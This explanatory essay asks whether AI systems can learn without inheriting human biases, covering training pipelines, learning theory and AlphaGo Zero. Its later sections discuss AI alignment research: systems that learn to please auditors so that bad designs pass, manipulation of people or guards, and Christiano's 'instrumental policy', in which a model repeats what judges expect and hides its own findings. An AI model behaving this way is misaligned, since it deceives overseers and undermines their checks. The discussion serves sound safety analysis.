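# Can AI systems build knowledge without inheriting human biases?

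## What counts as human input, and how it reaches an AI system

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in wide use learn from material people made, such as books, web pages, computer code, and judgements about which of two answers is better. People also set these systems' goals, design their internal structure, and write the tests a company uses to decide whether a system is ready. Any of these contributions can pass on people's systematic mistakes and prejudices. Researchers disagree about whether a system could still work out and check knowledge on its own, and about how much of the inherited bias a developer can remove.

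"Human input" means everything that people contribute to a system, which is much more than text. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, trained on no human games, but people gave it the rules and designed its network.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, divides the training that follows into pretraining and post-training.

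In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the token that actually came next had probability p, the penalty is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. An algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to more text. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, stresses that the only measure of quality in this procedure is how closely the model's probabilities match those of human writing. Truth affects the penalty only insofar as people write true sentences more often than false ones.

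The product, called a base model, continues documents but is generally not yet suited to practical tasks, so developers train it further. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first train the base model on good examples of requests and responses. They then have it produce several responses to one request, ask people to rank them, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with.

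Another method replaces the raters with an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a version in which a rule-based function compares the model's output with a reference answer and rewards a match. A verifier is any procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, such as a rule of this kind, a proof checker, a program test or a human judge.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole production run, since the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released every stage of it. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion more focused on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion focused on long documents. They then used training on example responses, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Along the way they tested candidate models and chose which to carry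 forward, which is as much a part of making a model as training is.

### Seven routes into the system

Human input reaches an AI system through the training data, the ratings, the stated goal or reward, the architecture and tokenizer, the settings of the training run, the choice of which version to keep, and the tests that define success. A hypothetical example shows how differently these routes work. A hospital group wants a system that judges which medical treatments are effective. One is a knee injection that doctors have recommended for decades and that, in this example, does nothing.

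The training data already favour the injection. Textbooks praise it, and journals published the few trials in which patients improved but not the ones that failed. Little is public about the training data of real systems, but the record is growing because the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a duty that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) discuss in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including the web archive Common Crawl, conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' settings), and material that experienced professionals wrote for the purpose. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists similar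 sources, along with physical texts and data from employees' use of internal models. Both companies also train on synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated, which in OpenAI's case include its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Using synthetic data does not by itself remove human influence, because a model that learned from people's writing can pass on what it learned. Developers also filter data for "quality", and a filter that ranks textbooks above patients' forums would, in the story, remove patients' complaints about the injection while keeping the praise.

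The hospital group then asks doctors to rate pairs of answers. Most doctors prefer the answer that recommends the injection, because it agrees with what they learned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company uses crowd workers for preference selection, among other tasks. Resnik objects that developers choose the raters and write their instructions, so RLHF adds the little-understood biases of a small group to those of the enormous number of people who wrote the training text. He also argues that, because training penalizes the model for drifting, ratings can move it only a limited way from what it learned in pretraining. Some developers have another model do the rating. This is cheaper at scale, but the rating model's biases may come with it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

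For arithmetic, an automatic reward is probably freer of human influence than a rater's judgment. For medicine, somebody must first define what "works" means, such as less pain after six weeks, being able to walk farther, or a longer life. Somebody must also supply the reference answers. If the hospital group takes them from current clinical guidelines, the system earns its reward for endorsing the injection, even though no rater was involved.

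The architecture is the layout of the network, and the tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before the network receives it. Neither resembles a medical opinion, but the choice of tokenizer can still affect what a model learns. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models across 54 tokenizers and, in their main comparison, held architecture, corpus, token budget and optimisation fixed. In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer affected prediction quality more than changing the random seed did, and no tokenizer was best for every language. Languages with a smaller share of the training text tended to be more sensitive to the choice (rank correlation −0.52). These effects are small compared with the differences between the languages themselves, which account for 99.4 per cent of the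 variance, but they come from an engineering decision alone. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, had earlier released fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers so that others could run such comparisons. Because of its tokenizer, the hospital's system might learn less from a trial report in Bengali than from the same report in English.

Settings include the size of each adjustment to the parameters and the proportion of each source in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, and in pretraining they repeated text they rated as high quality. If the hospital's engineers included the medical textbooks three times, the training data would contain three times as much of their praise for the injection, though nobody had written anything new about it.

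Selection among versions is easier to overlook. Suppose the engineers train five versions and discard the one that rates the injection as useless, because the medical director takes that rating for a fault. When people reject designs that look wrong to them, the surviving designs lean towards whatever looks right. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, call this pressure "outer-loop optimisation". They argue that it is weaker than the pressure from training on human judgements directly, since it acts less often. The reasoning is plausible, but they offer no measurement.

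Tests come last, but they shape much of the work before them. Ettinger and colleagues built a collection of benchmarks to guide decisions during development, grouping scores by ability and removing some noisy tasks. Even the scoring formula involves a judgement. Resnik relays a reviewer's example, the F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision (here, the share of endorsed treatments that work) and recall (the share of working treatments that the system endorses). A doctor who fears useless operations more than missed cures would not weigh them equally. And if the answer key wrongly lists the injection as effective, a system that correctly concludes otherwise loses a mark.

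### Three things people call bias

The hospital's system could make two different kinds of error, one about women and one about injections. The first kind is prejudice about groups, which is one thing "bias" can mean. Resnik gives the example of the word "nurse", which often appears near both "hospital" and "she" in English text. The association with "hospital" is part of the word's meaning, while the association with "she" reflects how a society happens to distribute its jobs. A model trained only on word patterns cannot tell the two apart. A model that judges treatments might learn to discount women's reports of pain in the same way.

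Human bias covers both prejudice and systematic errors of judgement, which need not involve any social group. For example, patients come for an injection when their knee is at its worst. Most would improve within weeks anyway, but the doctor credits the injection. Every doctor in the country can make this mistake in good faith.

Inductive bias, by contrast, is the set of assumptions that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose patients improve by 10 points on 10 milligrams of a drug and by 20 points on 20 milligrams. A straight line and a curve that levels off can both pass exactly through these two observations, but at 40 milligrams the line predicts 40 points and the curve might predict 25. Without some preference, a learner can't choose between them, and there is a proof that all learning requires such assumptions. Having a preference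 is therefore not a defect, although people often supply it, for example through the architecture.

Resnik tries to put the value-free sense into a formula. He takes the distribution of a system's outputs given its input, P(o|a), and the distribution when one ignores the input, P(o), and defines bias as

B = 1 / D( P(o|a) ‖ P(o) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A system that endorses nine treatments in ten whatever the trials found has a divergence of zero and therefore infinite bias. This captures stubbornness in a finished system rather well. It does not capture inductive bias, because a learner can assume straight lines and still respond to every new data point.

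To measure harmful bias, he compares the outputs with and without information that it would be wrong to use, such as a patient's ethnicity. The idea is sound, but he keeps the inverse in this second formula, apparently by mistake. As printed, the formula gives the greatest harm when the forbidden information doesn't change the outputs.

### Looking inside with probes

To compare a system with and without some piece of information, one has to know where the information sits. A network turns its input into vectors, long lists of numbers, one set at each of its layers. These are its learned representations, so called because training, and no engineer, settled what the numbers encode. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a given property out of them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the simplest type, for which *Understanding AI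 from the Inside* (2026) gives the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b).

Here h is the representation, W and b are values the probe learns from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction.

A researcher could collect a thousand trial reports, half of them from trials that a manufacturer paid for, and feed them to the treatment judge. The researcher could then train a probe to predict the funding from the resulting vectors for 800 of the reports. If the probe identifies the funding correctly in 190 of the remaining 200, the vectors contain information about who paid, but the judge may or may not use that information in its verdicts. If the probe scores poorly, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. A more powerful probe may find information that a simple one misses, but it may also pick up features that the network never uses, a risk described in the survey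 *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Researchers also use probes to test concept erasure, the attempt to alter representations so that a chosen property can no longer be read from them.

### Copied agreement and independent agreement

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ],

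with the sum running over all pairs of values. It is zero when the variables are independent. Let X be the system's verdict on a treatment and Y the doctors' verdict, each either "works" or "does not". Out of 100 treatments, both say "works" for 40, both say "does not" for 40, and they differ on 20, ten each way. Each verdict on its own is an even split, so independence would put 25 treatments in each of the four cells. The sum is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1 bit.

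The mutual information between a system's verdicts and the doctors' doesn't measure how much the system took from the doctors, because two very different systems can produce the same value. Suppose that 50 of the 100 treatments work and that the doctors are right about 80 of the 100, with ten errors in each direction. One system has access to every trial, published or not, and gets all 100 treatments right. The other has no access to trials. It copies the doctors' verdicts but reverses a fifth of them, chosen at random in equal proportion from the right and wrong ones. Each system agrees with the doctors on 80 treatments, and in each case the mutual information is 0.28 bits. But the first system repeats none of the doctors' 20 errors, while the second repeats 16.

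The relevant measure is the mutual information that remains once the truth is held fixed, which is about 0.18 bits for the copying system and zero for the system that read the trials. But computing it requires knowing the truth, and nobody knows the truth about the questions where we most want new knowledge.

This is why "human-derived" is hard to define. The natural definition is information that a system has because of human input, rather than what any learner would find in the task itself. A correct belief about a good treatment may fit both descriptions, and the system's output looks the same either way. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, but not proof. Doctors endorse the knee injection because the failed trials are missing from the published record. A system that worked only from that record, and never read a doctor's opinion, would inherit the gap and make the same mistake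 on its own.

Kumar and Garrabrant see a practical danger in human models, meaning a system's learned ability to predict what people think, say or approve of. If a system with this ability designs a city's transit network, human inspection of the design is a weak test, because the system was able to produce what looks good to inspectors. They express this as higher mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them. The two treatment judges suggest a correction. A system that finds the truth will also share information with competent auditors, so dependence does damage where the auditors are wrong. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models altogether is difficult, because even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

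This raises three questions, about creating knowledge, checking it and removing inherited errors, and each calls for different kinds of evidence. Could a system discover that the injection is useless if everything it read, and everyone who rated it, favoured the injection? If it did report this, what other than the doctors' agreement could show that the result is right and not a malfunction? And if a developer learns that the system has inherited the doctors' error and wants to remove it, how can they tell whether the error is gone or only harder to detect?

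## Arguments over whether human input can be excluded, and whether it should be

A system that had never read a doctor's opinion would still need an assumption to generalize from the patients in its data to patients it knows nothing about. The mathematics of learning largely settles whether that assumption has to come from people. AI safety researchers separately dispute whether developers should exclude human input, if they can. Their arguments are less formal and their disagreement is wider.

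### Why a learner cannot start from nothing

Suppose a learner has to judge whether each of three treatments, A, B and C, works. There are eight possible sets of answers (2 × 2 × 2). The learner observes that A and B both work, which rules out six of the eight. The remaining two differ only on whether C works, so the observations give no reason to prefer either answer. A learner that predicts "C works" must therefore have assumed something extra, for instance that treatments tend to resemble one another.

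Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in 1980 that generalising always requires a bias of this sort. A learner that starts with every possible rule and only eliminates those that conflict with its observations can repeat what it has seen, but its remaining rules are evenly split on everything else. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. If a learner has observed m of n inputs, each with k possible labels, k^(n−m) rules fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of them assign each possible label to any given unobserved input. For the three treatments, two rules remain, one for each answer about C.

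It is tempting to reply that some rules are simply more natural than others. Ebtekar and colleagues put pressure on that feeling with a function whose inputs and outputs run from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0? The obvious rule, f(x) = x, gives 0. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

also fits all three observations, and it gives 9. One might complain that the second rule comes from an enormous family of cubic formulas, in which something will always fit, while the first belongs to the small family of straight lines. There are 361 such lines. Yet the formulas x³ − 4x² + ax + b also number exactly 361, and the odd rule is one of them. Learning theorists recommend small families, because a rule from a small family that fits the observed data will probably fit new data about as well.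 They have no general way of telling which small family contains a rule that fits at all.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) presents what people now call a no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on unseen inputs in equally many situations. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing whichever learning method does best on held-out data. Over all situations, it has no advantage over choosing whichever method does worst.

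*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with someone who tries to predict on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three histories, and wrong all three times in one. Its average error across the eight histories is therefore one half, the same as guessing.

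The theorem's average gives every possible history equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this already assumes that learning is impossible, because the past then carries no information about the future. Nobody has a good reason to believe this about the actual world, so the theorem does not show that all methods are equally good here. It does show that no method working from data alone will succeed in every situation. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the same idea with a formula in which a learner's performance is the inner product of two lists of numbers, both indexed by the possible target functions. Roughly, one list describes the learner and the other describes the world, and the learner does well to the extent that they match.

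Ebtekar and colleagues show that having the learner pick up its assumptions from experience, with no help from people, raises the same problem again. If each past problem revealed one complete function, guessing the next function from the earlier ones would still be a learning problem, and the same count would apply. They make the same point about evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function, given that number, returns the same number. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors are right about those three. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will live through a fourth day with a new number.

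Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing mechanisms. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that functions which simple circuits can compute were therefore overrepresented in real populations from the beginning. If they are right, selection already had these functions to act on, and the oldest inductive bias on Earth came from chemistry, long before humans existed.

### Solomonoff induction and the choice of machine

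The nearest thing to a neutral starting point is a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes it as an attempt to build a universal predictor from computability. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, is given a program made of random coin flips. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so short programs come up far more often than long ones. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the sequence x. After x has been observed, the method assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. In effect, it treats every program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

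The method comes with a strong guarantee, and the proof takes one line. Let ν be any predictor in the mixture and w its weight. Since M(x) includes w·ν(x) as one of its parts, it is at least that large, and taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w).

Solomonoff's method and a predictor ν can both be scored by the total penalty for their predictions, the same kind of penalty that language models receive in pretraining. If ν corresponds to a program of 100 bits, the method's total penalty exceeds ν's by at most 100 bits, even over a million observations. Nobody has to say in advance which predictor is right.

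Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, as Sterkenburg shows by adapting an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that some program did eventually learn every pattern that a program can produce. At each step, we could run it to forecast the next bit, then choose a bit to which it assigned a probability of no more than 50 per cent. Continuing forever would produce a sequence that a program can generate but the predictor never learns, which contradicts the supposition. Solomonoff's method avoids this contradiction only because no program computes its forecasts. A program can produce successive approximations to a forecast, but it can never establish how close the latest one is. If we add a rule for when to stop and act, and a computer can follow that rule, the result is an ordinary program, so Putnam's argument applies to it. There are practical methods related to Solomonoff's, such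 as self-play pretraining, in which a system learns from tasks it generates itself.

The other difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and there are infinitely many universal computers. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than a string that switches from zeros to ones partway through, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the switching string is simpler. The two machines therefore lead to different forecasts after a run of zeros. The theory contains no reason to prefer the natural machine, so a person has to choose which one to use.

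Defenders answer that the choice of universal computer matters little in the long run. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so program lengths on the two differ by at most a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice is a problem only for short sequences. A 1,000-bit translation program would matter little with a million observations, but it could determine the predictions for a rare disease with forty recorded patients. Sterkenburg adds that even in the long run, for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never settle on the same values.

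The 2011 treatise also suggests handling short sequences by putting prior knowledge before the data, in the extreme case all of science. This makes the sequence long enough that the choice of machine hardly matters. But it doesn't exclude human input, since people produced that knowledge, including the medical journals with their missing trials. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found a universal machine that he considered objective, but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He regarded subjectivity as a desirable and necessary feature of the method.

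Ebtekar and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They give the universal computer access to a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the web, and call the combination an information vantage point. They then prove that another predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction from that vantage point only to the extent that the predictor's code contains information about the data that the store lacks. They consider this the only known answer to the no-free-lunch problem. Sterkenburg, by contrast, argues that if a method must be computable, we should conclude that there is no universal method, and that a definition that comes close is no substitute. I think they disagree largely about what an ideal is for, since both accept that a working system must begin with a restrictive bias.

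### Needing assumptions and needing human prejudices

It follows that no learner generalises without assumptions, but those assumptions need not be human prejudices. Inferring that they must be is a logical mistake, because every learner can have some bias without all learners sharing the same one. For example, a preference for short programs, or for treating the order of the patients as irrelevant, involves no assumption about knee injections or women's reports of pain.

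People usually choose a learning algorithm's assumptions, even when those assumptions have nothing to do with people. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard algorithms need two inputs, the data and a model, meaning an explicit set of candidate hypotheses. One can prove that such an algorithm does well relative to the model it receives, but the proof does not cover where the model came from. An innocent assumption can also do harm when the data are lopsided. Suppose that nine tenths of the patients in a trial are men and that the drug works differently in women. A learner with a strong preference for simple rules may settle on one rule for everybody, and that rule will be the one that fits the men, even if the engineer who chose the preference had no view about women.

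The theory of the vantage point gives little support to the idea that a system predicts better if it knows nothing about people. Extra background information adds at most a small fixed penalty for the ideal learner described by Ebtekar and colleagues, because the learner can ignore whatever doesn't help. Textbooks that praise the injection would barely mislead it if its score depended on what happened to patients. Real systems fall short of this ideal because their computation is limited and developers score them largely on predicting what people wrote and on pleasing raters. Still, the case for leaving people out has to rest mainly on something other than accuracy.

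### An auditor the system has learned to please

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant base the case for excluding human input on safety. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures we use to find out, such as asking for approval after a short inspection. An AI's model of humans predicts only the results of those procedures, so in their example of an AI that designs a transit network, Kumar and Garrabrant distrust human inspection of the design.

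They compare this to an exam. The mark is a fair measure of what a student knows if the student has studied the subject, but if the student has only practised on past papers, it mostly measures skill at passing, and a higher mark is even weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system proposes 1,000 transit designs, of which 10 per cent are good, and an auditor approves 95 per cent of the good ones. The auditor also approves 10 per cent of the bad designs if the system has no information about the auditor, but 60 per cent if the system has learned what the auditor likes.

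| | System ignorant of the auditor | System that has learned to please |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Bad designs that pass | 90 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| All designs that pass | 185 | 635 |
| Chance that a passed design is good | about 51% | about 15% |

The auditor has the same expertise in both cases and recognises good designs equally well, but approval is much weaker evidence of a good design in the second. The auditor would not notice, because the second system looks more successful, with more than three times as many designs that pass.

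The calculation holds the share of good designs at 10 per cent, but a system that understands passengers may also design better transit. If it pleased the auditor well enough to get 60 per cent of its bad designs approved, 40 per cent of its designs would have to be good for an approved design to again have a 51 per cent chance of being good. Knowledge of people could conceivably improve the designs that much. The audit argument therefore depends on whether that knowledge does more to improve designs or to get bad ones approved, and Kumar and Garrabrant give no measurements that would settle this.

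### Bugs, manipulation and simulated people

Kumar and Garrabrant next consider mistakes in building the system. If engineers intend a limited task but a coding error makes the system pursue some objective without limit, the outcome is likely to be worse if the objective refers to people. If a programmer reverses a plus and a minus sign in a puzzle solver, it avoids solving puzzles. The same error in a system that represents human suffering in detail, so as to reduce it, might produce one that increases it. They claim that, however likely catastrophes from bugs are overall, training with human models makes the very worst ones more likely, because those depend on information about people. Outsiders pose a related danger. If a system accurately encodes what we care about and tries to protect it, somebody who wants to control the system can threaten those things.

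A system could manipulate people even if its objective contains no bug. To hide its activity or talk its way past a guard, it has to predict which mistakes people make and what they overlook, and a good psychological model lets it do that. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling and human manipulation as close together in the space of possible designs, so that a small departure from the intended design could turn one into the other. I find it more persuasive to say that the two are close because they are hard to tell apart. An inspector who looks inside a system may be able to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. It is much harder to distinguish an honest use of a human model from a manipulative one, because both involve predicting how a person will react. A ban on all human models would therefore be easier for a developer to enforce.

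Two more arguments depend on the idea that predicting people in enough detail may amount to simulating them. The first concerns "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally significant beings that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally. The second is that people pursue goals, so a system that models them may come to contain parts that pursue goals too, perhaps the wrong ones. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think the added risk from such unexpected agents is small. Both arguments seem weaker than the one about audits. A crude statistical summary of which answers get approval is already a human model, and it is hard to see how it could contain a being that suffers.

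### What it would cost to leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge difficulties with excluding human models. Even if a system without them could prove any theorem or manufacture things atom by atom, it is not obvious how anyone would use it to reach a better future, because getting from theorems to things worth having requires knowing what people want. People usually forget something when they write down what they want as an explicit objective, so developers let systems infer what was meant. On some tasks, copying human thought may also be the best way to perform well.

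Advocates of excluding human input have to concede that tasks reveal information about their makers. This is obvious for a transit network, which exists to carry passengers. But even if engineers reduce the problem to an abstract puzzle about moving tokens between nodes of a graph, the tokens still flow towards the centre at one time and outwards about nine hours later, five days out of seven. From this pattern, a capable system could infer a good deal about the people behind the task, including that they sleep, work and take weekends. Developers can reduce this leakage but not eliminate it.

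The general objection can be put in terms of bits of information. If a system could end up with any of about a billion behaviours (2³⁰), and 1,024 of them (2¹⁰) are acceptable, somebody must supply 20 bits to reach the acceptable ones, because each bit halves the field. A general instruction such as "avoid large side effects" supplies a few. The rest must come from people, and a system that has received and correctly understood many bits about what people want has acquired a model of humans. On this view, the systems that know people best will be the most useful, and keeping a system ignorant of people will limit how useful it can become.

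The objection is sound for an AI personal assistant but weaker for an AI mathematician, because a precise theorem statement and a proof checker specify the wanted output almost completely and involve very little psychology. How useful a system can be without human input therefore depends on the task. A developer can safely accept a less useful system only if rivals are not free to build the more useful one, which would take either strong international coordination or a single developer with a long lead.

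Another reply is that keeping a system ignorant of people makes it harder to supervise. If people judge only results, such as whether a predicted protein shape matches the measured one, their judgements can be fairly independent of human psychology. If they also judge the reasoning behind the results, every judgement teaches the system something about how people think and what reassures them. To keep the system from modelling people, a developer would therefore have to give up oversight of its reasoning, which might be one of the best protections available. The system would have to discover how to reason through a long blind search, somewhat as evolution did, and the resulting reasoning might be alien and very difficult to follow.

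A system that learns under close human supervision may learn to satisfy its supervisors, while one that learns without it may reason badly, or towards the wrong goal, in ways that nobody can understand. No one has shown which risk is greater, and the answer may depend on how capable the system is. A moderately capable physics system that knows nothing about people would probably struggle to deceive them. A far more capable system with goals of its own could learn about people whenever it had a reason to, so its early ignorance would offer little protection.

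Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their arguments are decisive, but they conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done very well or not at all. They also want more engineering work on systems that do not model humans, and suggest that training in computer-generated virtual environments would be less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video. Most large developers have since trained on enormous amounts of human text instead.

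### Hiding people from the system

Suppose people train a system to answer questions by rewarding the answers they judge correct. The developer hopes the system will report what it has worked out, but a system with a model of human judges could earn the same reward by predicting their answers and repeating them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the instrumental policy. The two policies give identical answers whenever the judges are right, so the training data cannot distinguish them.

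The policies give different answers about the knee injection. After analysing every unpublished trial, the system may represent in its internal vectors that the injection does nothing. Under the instrumental policy, it still answers that the injection works, because the doctors would say so, and nobody learns what it discovered.

Another concern is that training may favour the instrumental policy. To answer honestly, a system must translate its own internal concepts, which may be nothing like ours, into human language. If it already has a human model, it can already connect language with the world as people understand it, and reusing that ability may be easier than learning a second translation.

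A developer could try to prevent this by hiding information about people. A system that knew nothing about them would have no human model to reuse, so it could not reach the instrumental policy by that route. But complete ignorance is unlikely, for the same reason that abstract tasks leak information about people. A trial report reveals which outcomes doctors thought worth measuring and how they classify diseases. A system could build a partial model of people from such traces, and training might then produce a mixture of honest answers and imitation. A little leakage might do no harm, but no one knows how much is safe.

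Hiding information from a system does even less to prevent a second way of inheriting human mistakes. Instead of reusing a ready-made human model, the system might work out from its observations how people picture the world, then translate its answers into that picture, mistakes included. The questions and approved answers used in training contain enough information to do this, and a developer cannot withhold them and still train the system to answer questions.

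These problems are examples of a general one that computer security specialists call "security through obscurity". A lock is poor if it protects a house only so long as burglars don't know how it works. Cryptographers therefore publish their methods and keep only a key secret, which they can make long enough to defeat any realistic attacker. Facts about human nature are a fixed set, and the world is full of clues to them, so a protection that depends on keeping them hidden gets weaker as AI systems improve at inference.

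A natural way to verify that a system has no model of humans is to train an adversary, a second network that tries to extract the forbidden information from the first network's internal states while the first learns to defeat it. This makes sense for information such as a patient's sex. The adversary has no prior information about the next patient's sex, so if its predictions are more accurate than chance, the information must have come from those internal states.

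"What people are like" is a different sort of fact, because it is the same in every example. An adversary trained to answer questions about people can learn the answers itself, so its success doesn't show that the first network contains anything about people. In principle one could repeat the entire training process in many worlds with different kinds of people and see whether the adversary could tell which world a network came from, but we have only one world. One could instead give the adversary too little time or computation to learn the facts. But then the first network may contain a great deal of information about people in a form too complicated for a weak adversary to read.

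These difficulties are a reason to look for methods that still work when the system understands people well. One proposal uses two labellers, a simple one and a more careful one that catches some of the simple one's errors. For the hospital's system, the simple labeller might be a doctor who reads published summaries, and the careful one a team with the complete patient records. The developer trains the system only on those of the simple labeller's answers that are almost certainly correct, then tests it on harder questions where the two labellers disagree. A system that has learned to imitate the doctor will repeat the doctor's mistakes and fail, while one that reports its own findings may pass. If the system fails, the developer starts again, which is expensive, or tries to alter the training so that honest answers become easier to learn than imitation. The test depends on the careful labels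 being correct, though, and a team that shares the doctor's mistake about the injection would pass a system that makes the same mistake.

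## Systems trained from scratch without human data

The rules of a board game determine who has won, so a system can find out whether it played well without human feedback. Even so, the first successful AlphaGo programs, which DeepMind built to play Go, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against themselves. One version defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later one, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

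DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) justified this approach in *AlphaGo Zero* by arguing that human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable" for some problems. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, adds that expert data may limit the performance of systems trained on it. Two earlier Go programs that learned through self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. The self-play programs that did well at chess, checkers and backgammon depended on features that people had designed by hand.

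### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero's network receives a board position and produces two things, a probability for each possible move and a score v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its parameters start out random, so its first games are nonsense. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every branch, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

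Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average score that earlier simulations found after the move, P is the probability the network assigns to it, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. For the first thirty moves of the game, the program picks a move at random, with probability proportional to N. After that, it plays the move with the highest N.

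Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, but the simulations visit them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. The search has then arrived at probabilities of 25, 69 and 6 per cent. These are usually better than the network's own, because the search examined what follows each move, so they can serve as a training target. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²,

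where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, π and p are the search's and the network's probabilities, and the last term keeps the parameters θ small. In the example, the middle term is 1.10 (with natural logarithms), and it would fall to 0.78 if the network matched the search exactly. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves again.

Self-play works because games end and the rules determine who won. That result is the only outside information about good play that the system receives. Without it, the network could just be recycling its own guesses.

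AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This version reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about 75 per cent of games. The larger network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

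AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used features that people had designed by hand. Because it differed in both ways, its loss to AlphaGo Zero does not show whether starting from human games held it back.

Another comparison better isolates the effect of the training data. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate human experts. It played better than the self-play version at first and ended up more accurate at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play version defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Judging the programs by their agreement with professionals would therefore have ranked the weaker one higher. Scoring a medical system against current guidelines carries the same risk. The experiment does not show that human games are useless, because the imitating network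 was not trained further through self-play.

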